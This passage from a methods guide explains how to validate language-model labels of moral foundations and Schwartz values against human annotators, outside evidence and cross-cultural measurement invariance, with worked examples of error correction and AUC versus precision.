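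*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the data show that replacing the human label increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. The model that never tags loyalty would fail this test, because substituting its labels would lower alpha from 0.65 to 0.31.

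The researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first. This rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt for each dataset, but that figure favours the models because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same test results. For moral judgments of real-life anecdotes, alpha among people was 0.38. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, while including one small open model lowered it to 0.08.

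Passing the test shows that the model agrees with the annotators about as well as another annotator would. If the annotators all misread loyalty, a model that misreads it the same way will pass, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. They also advise against relying on the test when agreement among the human annotators is very low (alpha below 0.2), since even random answers can then pass. In the Twitter corpus, every foundation has at least one topic with a kappa below 0.2.

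A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for one group. On the chatbot safety ratings that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, four models passed when the test pooled all annotators, but three of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed when it used only Latino and Latina annotators. A team that wants to preserve such differences should run the test separately for each group, which requires at least three annotators from every group on each item.

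### Correcting the share of tagged posts

A team that only wants to know how common loyalty is can use an imperfect model if it knows the error rates. Suppose a share $\theta$ of posts truly express loyalty, and the model finds a share $s$ of them and wrongly tags a share $f$ of the rest. The share of posts it tags is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

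*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from research on medical screening. If a model tags 30% of posts, finds 70% of true cases and wrongly tags 10% of the rest, the corrected share is

$$\theta = \frac{0.30-0.10}{0.70-0.10} = 0.33$$

Among 1,000 posts, about 333 express loyalty. The model finds 233 of those and wrongly tags 67 others, which makes 300 tags. The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so the 67 posts still have the wrong tag.

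A team has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from human labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Small errors in these estimates can matter. If the true false alarm rate in the example were 15% instead of 10%, the corrected share would be 27%. The closer $s$ is to $f$, the more the division magnifies such errors.

The error rates must come from the same kind of text, with the same model, prompt and definition of a true case. In *The Moral Gap*, Claude Sonnet 4 tagged about 14% of Reddit comments as loyalty. Correcting this with the study's own error rates gives about 11%, which matches the share in its any-annotator labels. Using the error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment* gives minus 8%, even though the comments come from the same corpus. A smaller mismatch would have produced a believable but wrong number. Even with suitable error rates, the correction only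 estimates the share that the human annotators would have tagged, so it doesn't measure loyalty if their labels don't.

Correcting two groups' results with the same error rates can even reverse the comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one language model to grade two others on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that used the same error rates for both put Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s-f$ = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). A study of whether liberals or conservatives express more loyalty could go wrong in the same way if the model recognised one side's loyalty more easily, so researchers should estimate error rates separately for each side.

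Fiedler got more dependable results from a method that starts with the human labels and uses the model only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human share in the sample} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{collection}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people tag loyalty in 35% of the checked sample, while the model tags it in 32% of the sample and 30% of the whole collection. The sample apparently contains slightly more loyalty than the collection does. Applying a weight $\lambda$ of 0.6 to the model's two-point difference lowers the estimate from 35% to 33.8%. The method gives a poor model a weight near zero, which keeps the estimate close to the human share. Each group still needs its own human labels, and even this method overestimated Gemma's lead on the biology questions.

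### Prompts and the choice of model

In *The Moral Gap*, a more elaborate prompt cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's miss rate for loyalty in Reddit comments from 58% to 26% but raised its false alarm rate from 9% to 35%. The share of comments it tagged as loyalty rose from about 13% to 39%. Depending on the prompt, a researcher who reported raw counts could have called loyalty fairly rare or very common.

Labels can depend heavily on which model assigns them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked people and language models to write the moral of a story, then had GPT-4o and Gemini tag the morals with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9% of the human-written morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini.

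This lets researchers pick a convenient result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that in 94.4% of comparisons where no real difference existed, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. The paper recommends registering all combinations in advance and reporting every result. Researchers studying loyalty, for example, could register three prompts and two models, and draw a conclusion only if the results point in the same direction.

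### Models that validate other models' labels

Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that their labels are right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 tag conversations about COVID-19 vaccination with 20 themes. Against the majority label of five crowdworkers, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44, but Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The models may have learned similar readings from overlapping training data, or the crowdworkers' labels may have been noisier.

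The problem is worse when a model labels text that it or a related model wrote. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, GPT-4o and Gemini both found values in nearly all the morals written by language models. GPT-4o found values much less often in the human-written morals, but Gemini only slightly less often. The paper suggests that models signal common values more explicitly than people do. But GPT-4o and Gemini had also written the model-written morals, so they may have been recognising their own way of phrasing values. Human labels on a sample of both sets would help separate the two explanations.

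Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to label reasoning by three models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5. For each step, GPT-OSS-120B divided 100 points among five ethical theories. Three people did the same for a small sample, and their scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with GPT-OSS-120B's (1 means identical proportions). A similarity this high is weak evidence of agreement because GPT-OSS-120B usually spread its points widely. If it gave the theories 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, a rater who gave every theory 20 points without reading the text would reach 0.89. The paper should have reported the similarity for such an even split as a baseline.

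Human review helps only if people could have reached a different answer. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to assign a Schwartz value to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Two annotators then rated how reasonable the assigned value was for each of 290 posts. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5, and the weighted kappa was 0.711. Both benevolence and security might seem reasonable for a post like the one about the dog, so the ratings show that the labels were defensible but not that the annotators would have chosen them. In the Russian study of Schwartz values, people chose a value themselves, although models had picked the texts and reference labels.

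### Annotators who follow the model's suggestions

Many teams show annotators the model's labels and ask for corrections. Schroeder and colleagues tested how this affects the labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Five people labelled each quote, either unaided or with a model's suggestions. The majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when annotators worked unaided and by 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

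Using the assisted labels as the reference raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The assisted labels also changed the substantive findings. Annotators found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 quotes when unaided and in 19 when given written suggestions.

Some of the suggestions may have improved the labels, since annotators can overlook a theme until somebody points it out, but the experiment had no expert labels to test this. Even so, labels made with a model's suggestions can't serve as an independent check on that model, and annotators who saw the same suggestions no longer agree independently. Teams can still use suggestions for the rest of the collection, provided annotators label the random check sample without them.

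## Testing value classifiers against independent evidence

The people who label a check sample, even without a model's suggestions, have usually labeled the classifier's training data with the same manual. A classifier that has learned their shared mistakes will still score well on held-out posts they labeled, so exposing those mistakes requires evidence from another source.

Scores on held-out posts can also lead a team to pick the wrong classifier. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) compared classifiers of moral foundations by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen post with the label higher than a randomly chosen post without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Mformer is a model fine-tuned on the Twitter and Reddit corpora and on news articles. The MoVa prompt runs on a general language model and needs no training. CHARM, the researchers' own classifier, is a fine-tuned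 version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test material | Mformer | MoVa prompt | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb on social norms | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb on chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

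Mformer and CHARM were both trained on material from the first three corpora. Mformer beats the MoVa prompt by 7 points on average on those three, but trails it by 7 points on the other four. A team that compared Mformer with the MoVa prompt only on held-out tweets would choose Mformer, which would probably be the worse choice for labeling anything else.

Chen and colleagues found the same reversal when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 examples from the first three corpora. Prompting without fine-tuning still performed best in 12 of 20 comparisons across five foundations and the four outside datasets. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse on new material, apparently because it learned the habits of particular annotators along with the foundations. Prompting may have had an unfair advantage on the vignettes, though, because psychologists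 published them in 2015 and the model's original training data could have included them with their labels.

### Transfer to corpora that other people built

Testing a classifier on another group's corpus, such as the hate speech dataset *MFTCXplain* by Trager, Vargas and colleagues, takes little work because the labels already exist. Fu and Rizoiu ran a version of this test on their own training material, leaving out one corpus at a time and checking how CHARM did on it.

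| Corpus left out | AUC on it with full training | AUC on it when left out | AUC on vignettes (0.89 with full training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Reddit | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| *MFTCXplain* | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The results imply, implausibly, that a classifier trained on thousands of tweets and news articles can barely recognise moral content in a Reddit comment. MoralBERT, an older and much smaller model trained only on tweets, reached 0.79 on Reddit comments and 0.80 on vignettes in the same paper. It is also odd that removing the Reddit comments from CHARM's training data should destroy its ability to classify vignettes, which it never trained on. Meanwhile, its AUC on *MFTCXplain* rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The second stage of CHARM's training uses only that dataset, so the versions trained on less data may have adapted to it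 too closely. Fu and Rizoiu read the results as showing the value of diverse training data. The results also suggest that CHARM's training is fragile, and they are a poor guide to how well moral classifiers transfer in general.

An outside corpus is a stronger test if its makers weren't involved in the training data. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Brendan Kennedy co-authored both the Twitter and the Reddit corpus, so a classifier may transfer between the two because they share one research group's conventions. The rules of thumb come from other teams, but those teams may also define loyalty differently.

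Word lists are the oldest tools, and researchers don't have to adapt them to a corpus. The first Moral Foundations Dictionary dates from 2009, and there are similar lists for Schwartz values. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ValuesML* that these lists only count words, so they misread ambiguous ones such as "party" and can't tell "freedom of" from "freedom to". Fine-tuned models such as MoralBERT and Mformer took context into account, and later researchers prompted language models instead. CHARM still uses a word list as an input, with scores for seven kinds of cooperation, including family and group. Without the list, CHARM's F1 on the vignettes fell from 0.67 to 0.50. On the rules of thumb about social norms, F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.41 but AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.79, so the list's benefit there depends on the measure.

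### High AUC with poor precision

Fu and Rizoiu also had three people label 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing CHARM's output. They used ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each moral foundation. CHARM's AUC averaged 0.842 against the majority labels, but its average precision was only 0.555.

Average precision goes through the tweets from the highest score to the lowest. At each tweet that really has the label, it calculates the share of tweets so far that have it. The final score is the average of those shares. A random ranking scores roughly the label's share of the sample.

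| Label | Tweets with the label, out of 100 | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 37 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 6 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Loyalty | 5 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Fairness | 2 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Purity | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CHARM detects harm and betrayal in tweets equally well, as measured by AUC. But most of the tweets it scores highest for betrayal are not examples of betrayal, whereas its top-scoring tweets for harm are mostly correct.

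The fairness figures show how this happens. They fit a ranking in which the two fairness tweets came sixth and seventh, behind five tweets that the annotators hadn't labelled as fairness. Each of the two then outranks 93 of the 98 other tweets:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{93+93}{98+98} = 0.95, \qquad \text{average precision} = \frac12\left(\frac16+\frac27\right) = 0.23$$

When only 2 of 100 tweets have a label, a classifier that wrongly flags five others can still have a high AUC, because five is a small share of the 98 tweets without the label. But most of the tweets it flags don't have the label.

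The check probably overstates CHARM's precision on the full collection. The researchers used CHARM's own predictions to choose tweets that covered every foundation and a range of moral intensity, so rare labels are likely to be even rarer in the rest of the collection. The figures for individual labels are also unstable. CHARM ranked all five purity tweets above the other 95, but one misplaced tweet would have lowered its perfect score. Fu and Rizoiu warn against relying on the results for rare labels. A team that needs the loyalty label would therefore need to test more loyalty posts, since an average over ten labels won't show how well CHARM detects loyalty.

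### Vignettes that isolate one value

Natural posts mix values, so few of them can test whether a classifier distinguishes one moral foundation from another. Vignettes are better suited to this test. Each is a short scene in which, ideally, a person violates exactly one foundation, such as a player telling a rival team about the coach's plans. A classifier passes if it labels that scene as a betrayal of loyalty and not as a violation of any other foundation.

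The standard set has 132 vignettes, with fewer than 20 for every foundation except care. When Fu and Rizoiu divided it into five parts and tested CHARM on each in turn, its F1 averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.67 in their main test. The vignettes all describe violations, so a good result doesn't show that a classifier recognises values being upheld, as when someone keeps a promise. The scenes are also far clearer than most real posts, so I would be worried if a classifier failed on them, but I wouldn't take a pass as strong evidence that it works on real posts.

 

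Vignettes can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with morality. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to expand the set to 1,325 vignettes, which human experts then reviewed. They included a control group of vignettes that violate a social norm but no moral foundation, so a tester can check whether a classifier responds to loyalty or to any odd behaviour. They also compared the groups' length and sentiment, and concluded that the lengths were comparable and that no shared negative tone set the moral vignettes apart.

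The second conclusion holds, but the first is too favorable. Loyalty scenes averaged 14.7 words and social norm scenes 11.9, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a classifier that only counted words would rank a loyalty scene above a social norm scene about 88% of the time. Sentiment alone would distinguish loyalty scenes, the most positive, from authority scenes, the most negative, about 84% of the time. Anyone who writes vignettes should match them on length and sentiment before testing a classifier.

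Yu and colleagues used the vignettes to find directions inside language models that correspond to each foundation, then checked whether these directions, rather than a finished classifier, also picked out labelled Reddit comments. The comments are a useful second test because sentence length in the vignettes is less likely to help there. The directions separated the comments for all five foundations in all seven base models, but the separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and weakest for loyalty. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the layer of each model where the separation was largest.

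A team can write a few pairs of its own to test for the mistake that worries it most. To find out whether a classifier confuses loyalty with family, the team could replace "I broke a promise to my grandfather" with "I ate lunch with my grandfather", and then with "I broke a promise to my teammate". The loyalty score should drop for the lunch sentence and stay high for the teammate sentence.

### Whether detected values form the predicted circle

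A team can test a classifier's output against Schwartz's circle of values without collecting new labels, by checking whether neighbouring values appear together more often than opposite ones. Scharfbillig and colleagues looked for this pattern in labels that experts on values had assigned by hand to 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Their study therefore tests the labels a classifier would learn from, not a classifier.

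For each pair of values, the researchers divided how often the two appear in the same sentence by how often they would do so by chance. A ratio of 1 means no association. Averaging their ratios for the ten basic values by distance around the circle shows the predicted pattern faintly.

| Steps apart on the circle | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
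| 5 (opposites) | 0.85, or 0.46 without hedonism and tradition |

Hedonism and tradition are on opposite sides of the circle but appear in the same sentence 2.41 times as often as chance would predict. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to festivals and national celebrations, where people enjoy themselves in traditional ways. That is plausible, but both values are also rare in the data, so a few texts could have a large effect on the ratio. The result for conformity and tradition is a bigger problem for the theory, because they share a segment of the circle but appear together only 0.33 times as often as chance would predict, one of the lowest ratios in the table.

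The labelling rules may have caused this. Annotators and curators mostly chose one dominant value per sentence, which explains why nearly all the ratios are below 1. Such a rule lowers the ratios most for neighbouring values, because similar values are more likely to fit the same sentence. A fairer test would let annotators score every value separately, or count which values appear in the same article.

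A classifier can also reproduce Schwartz's circle for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues found that asking about all moral foundations at once, instead of one at a time, raised F1 for authority on Reddit from 0.21 to 0.43. They think the model uses its answers about some foundations to help decide the others. If so, correlations between the labels may come from the model's learned associations between moral concepts rather than from the texts. The same would apply to a prompt that lists Schwartz's ten values. If a classifier's labels fit the circle much better than human labels for the same texts do, the team should ask about each value separately and check whether the circle still appears.

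### Ruling out sentiment, topic and party names

A value classifier should measure the value itself, not something simpler that tends to accompany it. *ValuesML* makes this easy to check for security, because its annotators recorded whether each sentence presents a value as attained or constrained. Most values appeared more often as attained, but security appeared more often as constrained, typically as a threat, so a classifier could learn to tag anything alarming as security. A team can test for this by comparing the share of security sentences the classifier finds when security is attained with the share it finds when security is constrained. If it misses most of the attained cases, it is partly detecting fear.

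A team can test whether a classifier responds to party names by swapping them. One text in the CHARM paper calls the politician Michael Bloomberg "another stupid Liberal politician" and says storm victims deserve resources more than a marathon does. Its reference labels are care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Replacing "Liberal" with "Conservative", and Bloomberg's name with a Republican's, leaves the complaint about the victims unchanged, so the care score should stay about the same. If a classifier's scores shift consistently across a few hundred such swaps, it isn't fit for comparing parties. To test whether a classifier relies on topic, a team can compare posts on a single subject. A loyalty classifier that works only because football posts score higher than recipes will do badly when tested only on football posts.

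Some classifiers have a built-in confounder. CHARM estimates whether a text is hate speech and uses that estimate to adjust its moral scores. This improved its results on several datasets, but a researcher who used CHARM to study whether hateful posts contain more moral language would partly be measuring the effect of that adjustment.

Psychologists combine such checks by measuring two values with two methods. In the table below, a classifier and a group of independent readers score the same posts for loyalty and care. The figures are invented.

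| | Classifier: loyalty | Classifier: care | Readers: loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: care** | low (0.20) | | |
| **Readers: loyalty** | high (0.60) | lowest (0.10) | |
| **Readers: care** | lowest (0.10) | high (0.60) | low (0.15) |

The two high correlations are between scores for the same value from different methods. The two lowest are between scores that share neither a value nor a method, so there is no common source to make them match. Correlations between loyalty and care within one method can be slightly higher, because a reader or a classifier may score some posts high on every value. They needn't be zero, since the two values may actually occur together in the posts.

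Now suppose another classifier gives high loyalty and care scores to any warm post about family, so that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.75. Its loyalty scores correlate at 0.40 with the readers' loyalty scores, which a paper might report as moderate validity, but they also correlate at 0.35 with the readers' care scores. The classifier picks up something that readers also notice, but it barely distinguishes loyalty from care, and reporting only the 0.40 would hide that.

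### Authors' questionnaire scores

Comparing texts with what their writers say about themselves takes more work, because the writers have to fill in a questionnaire. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used 3,641 texts from the YourMorals data, which pair people's writing with their answers about moral concerns. People who cared more about purity used more religious words ($r = 0.206$), and people who cared more about loyalty used more family words ($r = 0.114$). These links are reliable but small, accounting for about 4% and 1% of the differences between people. Models that used the whole text predicted writers' moral concerns with an F1 of 0.640, against 0.521 for guessing.

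A loyalty classifier can't be expected to do much better, and a weak correlation doesn't prove it wrong, because the values a text expresses can differ from those its author holds. The pattern of correlations is more useful than their size. Suppose a classifier's purity scores, averaged over many posts per person, track people's answers to questions about purity more closely than their answers about loyalty. That is modest evidence that the classifier distinguishes purity from loyalty.

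For a different purpose, the researchers also had language models polish the texts, which mostly preserved their meaning by an automatic measure of similarity. The F1 for predicting moral concerns then fell to 0.578, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may come from applying a model to a new style of writing, but it suggests that the predictions relied partly on how people write, not only on what they say. Polishing shouldn't change a label for what a text expresses, so a team can run its classifier before and after polishing and count how many labels change. The polished texts also made their writers look more morally concerned than their answers showed, so a rise in moral language since 2022 could partly reflect the spread of writing assistants.

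### Behaviour and group differences

The most demanding tests check whether labels predict people's behavior or a group difference that the researchers specified beforehand. Fu and Rizoiu used retweets from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic to compare pairs of Twitter users in which one had retweeted the other more than five times with pairs that had no such link. CHARM assigned more similar moral profiles to users in the retweeting pairs (0.934, where 1 means identical proportions) than to users in the other pairs (0.892). Users were most like the people they retweeted in loyalty ($r = 0.46$) and least like them in purity ($r = 0.27$).

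This shows that the scores carry information about real behaviour, but it isn't strong evidence that they measure morality. People retweet accounts that write about the same topics they do, so if CHARM gives higher loyalty scores to tweets about the nation, users who share that topic will match on loyalty too. The researchers compared the network with randomly rewired ones, which accounts for how active each user was but not for topic. Adding moral scores to a model that already used users' interactions, popularity and biographies also raised its AUC only from 0.90 to 0.92.

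The study also didn't predict which foundation would be strongest. It cites an earlier paper titled *Purity Homophily in Social Networks*, which would have made purity the natural prediction, but purity turned out weakest. This difference doesn't refute CHARM, since the two studies cover different users and topics. It does show why a prediction should come before the result, because almost any foundation could have ranked first and seemed reasonable afterward.

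Scharfbillig and colleagues ran a similar test on political parties, applying a classifier trained on their dataset to manifestos from seven European countries. Green parties scored highest on protecting nature, conservative parties on tradition, liberal parties on self-direction, and social democratic and other left-wing parties on concern for equality and tolerance. The researchers call this tentative support, which seems right, because a manifesto with a long chapter on climate policy will score high on nature even if the classifier only detects the topic. Nationalist and radical right parties also scored highest on caring for people close to them and on humility, which few people would have predicted from the usual contrast between left and right. The training data included excerpts from recent manifestos in these countries, so the classifier may have been tested on some of the text it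 was trained on. A better test would predict the differences before running the classifier and choose ones that topic can't explain, such as differences between two parties' chapters on immigration.

### When every criterion is doubtful

A sceptic can object that none of this evidence is solid enough to judge a classifier. Other people's labels contain mistakes. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues used, annotators applied the label "tradition" to an argument that homeschooling deprives children of life skills and contact with their peers. The MoVa prompt did not apply that label, and its answer was not clearly wrong. Vignettes are artificial, the circle describes people's motives rather than their sentences, and people retweet for many reasons.

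Each test is doubtful on its own, but several together can give stronger evidence. Suppose a classifier that really detects loyalty has an 80% chance of passing each test, and one that reacts to family words has a 40% chance. Each pass then doubles the odds in favour of the first classifier, and three passes multiply them by eight, provided the tests can mislead for unrelated reasons. If reacting to family words would be enough to pass all three tests, the last two passes add almost nothing. A team should therefore choose tests with different weaknesses, including at least one that a classifier relying on the most likely shortcut would fail.

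Even questionnaire items may reflect more than one value. Chen and colleagues used the MoVa prompt to label the items in three questionnaires. The labels always included the intended value, but 17 of the 40 items in a Schwartz questionnaire also received at least one other. For example, an item about being curious was labelled as both self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz's theory places these two values next to each other on its circle, so some overlap is to be expected.

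Another item says that when the government makes laws, the first principle should be fair treatment for everyone. The prompt gave it 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority. Chen and colleagues treat this as a possible flaw in the item and suggest a version that doesn't mention the government. But the classifier may just have reacted to the words "government" and "laws". Existing survey answers could help decide between these explanations. If people who agree with this item also tend to agree with the authority items, beyond what their other fairness answers would predict, the item probably mixes two values. If they don't, the high authority score more likely reflects the item's topic than a value it expresses.

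## Checking that labels mean the same across languages and cultures

A questionnaire item that mixes fairness with authority may mix them differently in different countries. People who distrust their government might react badly to an item that mentions it, however much they care about fairness. Comparing their fairness scores with those of a more trusting country would then partly measure trust in government. Value labels on texts have the same weakness. A loyalty classifier can do well on both English and Polish posts and still count different things as loyalty in the two languages.

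### Three levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a measure relates to its construct in the same way in every group. Psychologists usually test it with a simple model of how people answer a questionnaire item:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{construct} + \text{error}$$

The construct is how strongly a person holds the value. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value gets one unit stronger, and the intercept is the average answer of people at zero on the value's scale. Invariance has three main levels, and each adds a condition to the one before.

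| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Only whether the values divide up in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the value |

To test a level, researchers force these numbers to be equal in all groups and check how much worse the model then fits people's answers.

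Suppose people in two countries rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that schools should teach children to be loyal to their country. In both countries, loyalty averages 1 on the underlying scale and the loading is 0.8. The intercept is 3.0 in the first country but 3.4 in the second, perhaps because people there heard the phrase every day at school and agree with it out of habit. The average answers are therefore 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 and 3.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.2. The gap of 0.4 comes entirely from the intercepts, so it would be wrong to read it as a difference in loyalty. Researchers could still compare how strongly loyalty rises with age in each country, because the loadings are the same.

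The scalar test can detect this if only one loyalty item has the higher intercept, because the second country will then score high on that item alone. But suppose people there are quicker to agree with anything, so that every loyalty item has an intercept 0.4 higher and the same loading. Their answers will look exactly like those of a more loyal country, and the questionnaire will pass the test. Researchers would need other evidence, such as people's behaviour, to tell whether they are more loyal or just quicker to agree.

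### The same errors in a classifier

For a yes/no label, the construct is 1 if the post expresses loyalty and 0 if it doesn't. The intercept is then the classifier's false-positive rate, and the loading is its recall (the share of loyal posts it finds) minus that rate. If a tool has a false-positive rate of 5% in two languages, but a recall of 80% in the first and 50% in the second, its intercept is 0.05 in both and its loadings are 0.75 and 0.45.

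| Per 100 posts | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that express loyalty | 20 | 20 |
| Loyal posts the tool tags | 16 | 10 |
| Other posts the tool tags | 4 | 4 |
| Share the tool reports | 20% | 14% |

A researcher who trusted the tool would conclude that speakers of the second language express 30% less loyalty. The figure for the first language is right only because four false tags happen to offset four missed posts. Correcting for the model's error rates would recover the true figure of 20% in both languages, but only if the researcher used each language's own error rates. Applying the first language's rates to the second would give 12%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

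Equal recall also doesn't show that a label means the same thing to both teams. The tool could find 80% of what each team calls loyalty even if one team's annotators count promises to relatives as loyalty and the other team's don't.

### Partial invariance and alignment

Questionnaires rarely have exactly equal intercepts across many countries, so researchers often settle for partial invariance, which keeps most items' parameters equal and lets a few differ. In the loyalty example, they would give the item about schools its own intercept in the second country and compare the countries using the remaining items. This works if they choose the right items to let differ, but if most items are biased in the same direction, the few unbiased ones will look biased.

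With dozens of countries, choosing the items by hand is impractical. The alignment method fits a separate model for each country, then searches for the country averages that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible. It penalises each difference by roughly its square root, which favours a few large differences over many small ones.

Suppose two countries answer five loyalty items, each with a loading of 1. The second country's average answer is the same as the first's on four items and 0.9 points higher on the fifth. If the second country is 0.18 points more loyal overall, four of its intercepts are 0.18 too low and one is 0.72 too high, so the penalty is $4\sqrt{0.18}+\sqrt{0.72} \approx 2.5$. If the countries are equally loyal and only the fifth item's intercept differs, the penalty is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. Alignment chooses the second explanation because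 its penalty is smaller. If the second country's averages were instead 0.4 points higher on all five items, alignment would report a real difference in loyalty, even if the cause was a habit of agreeing.

### Results for moral and value questionnaires

Researchers judge these models partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit. Common targets are a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06.

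The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire did badly when its 20-item version was tested on students in 27 countries, in a study cited in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* by Atari, Haidt and colleagues. The five-foundation model failed in all of the first nine countries because it estimated at least one correlation between two foundations above 1, which is impossible. The intended structure therefore didn't reach even the configural level, which suggests that people's answers did not separate into five values. The researchers then regrouped the items to suit the data, and the new model ran in six of the next nine countries. Its CFI was 0.87 with no parameters forced to be equal across countries, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts. The test may have been somewhat harsh, since there were only four items per foundation and everyone answered them in the same order.

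In 2023, Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire with 36 new items and six foundations, after splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. The CFI was 0.896 and the RMSEA 0.052, which they describe as strong evidence that the same six-part structure holds everywhere. That seems generous, because the CFI is below the usual target. They had also used the same people's answers to pick the 36 items from a pool of 50, so the fit in new countries would probably be a little worse.

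They then used alignment. Each foundation has six items, which makes 114 intercepts across 19 countries. Under a common rule, a questionnaire is acceptable if no more than 25% of these intercepts differ.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differ, out of 114 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
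| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

The loadings were nearly all equal, so the questionnaire comes close to metric invariance for every foundation. It reaches approximate scalar invariance for all except purity, but loyalty would also have failed with one more differing intercept. Atari and colleagues attribute purity's problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, although these two countries account for only 10 of the 45 differing intercepts. The most inconsistent item, which compares the human body to a temple, was also a poor purity item in the pooled data, where it was more strongly linked to authority than to purity.

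Purity also showed the largest cultural differences in the study. People in countries culturally further from the United States scored higher on all six foundations, and the correlation was strongest for purity (0.43). On the five-point scale, Egypt averaged 4.19 for purity and Ireland 2.51. Differences in intercepts alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the order of Ireland, Chile (2.54) and New Zealand (2.58) is not reliable.

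A country can also have unusual scores on the foundations that passed. Japan had the lowest average on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority, by 0.34 to 0.81 points. Japanese respondents may care less about all five, or they may be more reluctant to choose high numbers. Alignment can't rule out the second explanation if the reluctance affects every item.

The Schwartz questionnaires have a similar record. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire for the 19 refined values on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. Almost all the values reached metric invariance, which supports comparing a value's correlations with other variables across groups, but not ranking the groups by their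 averages. Shorter versions can do worse. In *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, Cieciuch and Davidov (2012) tested the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey in Germany and Poland. Even between these neighbouring countries, it reached partial scalar invariance for only seven values.

### How strict the tests should be

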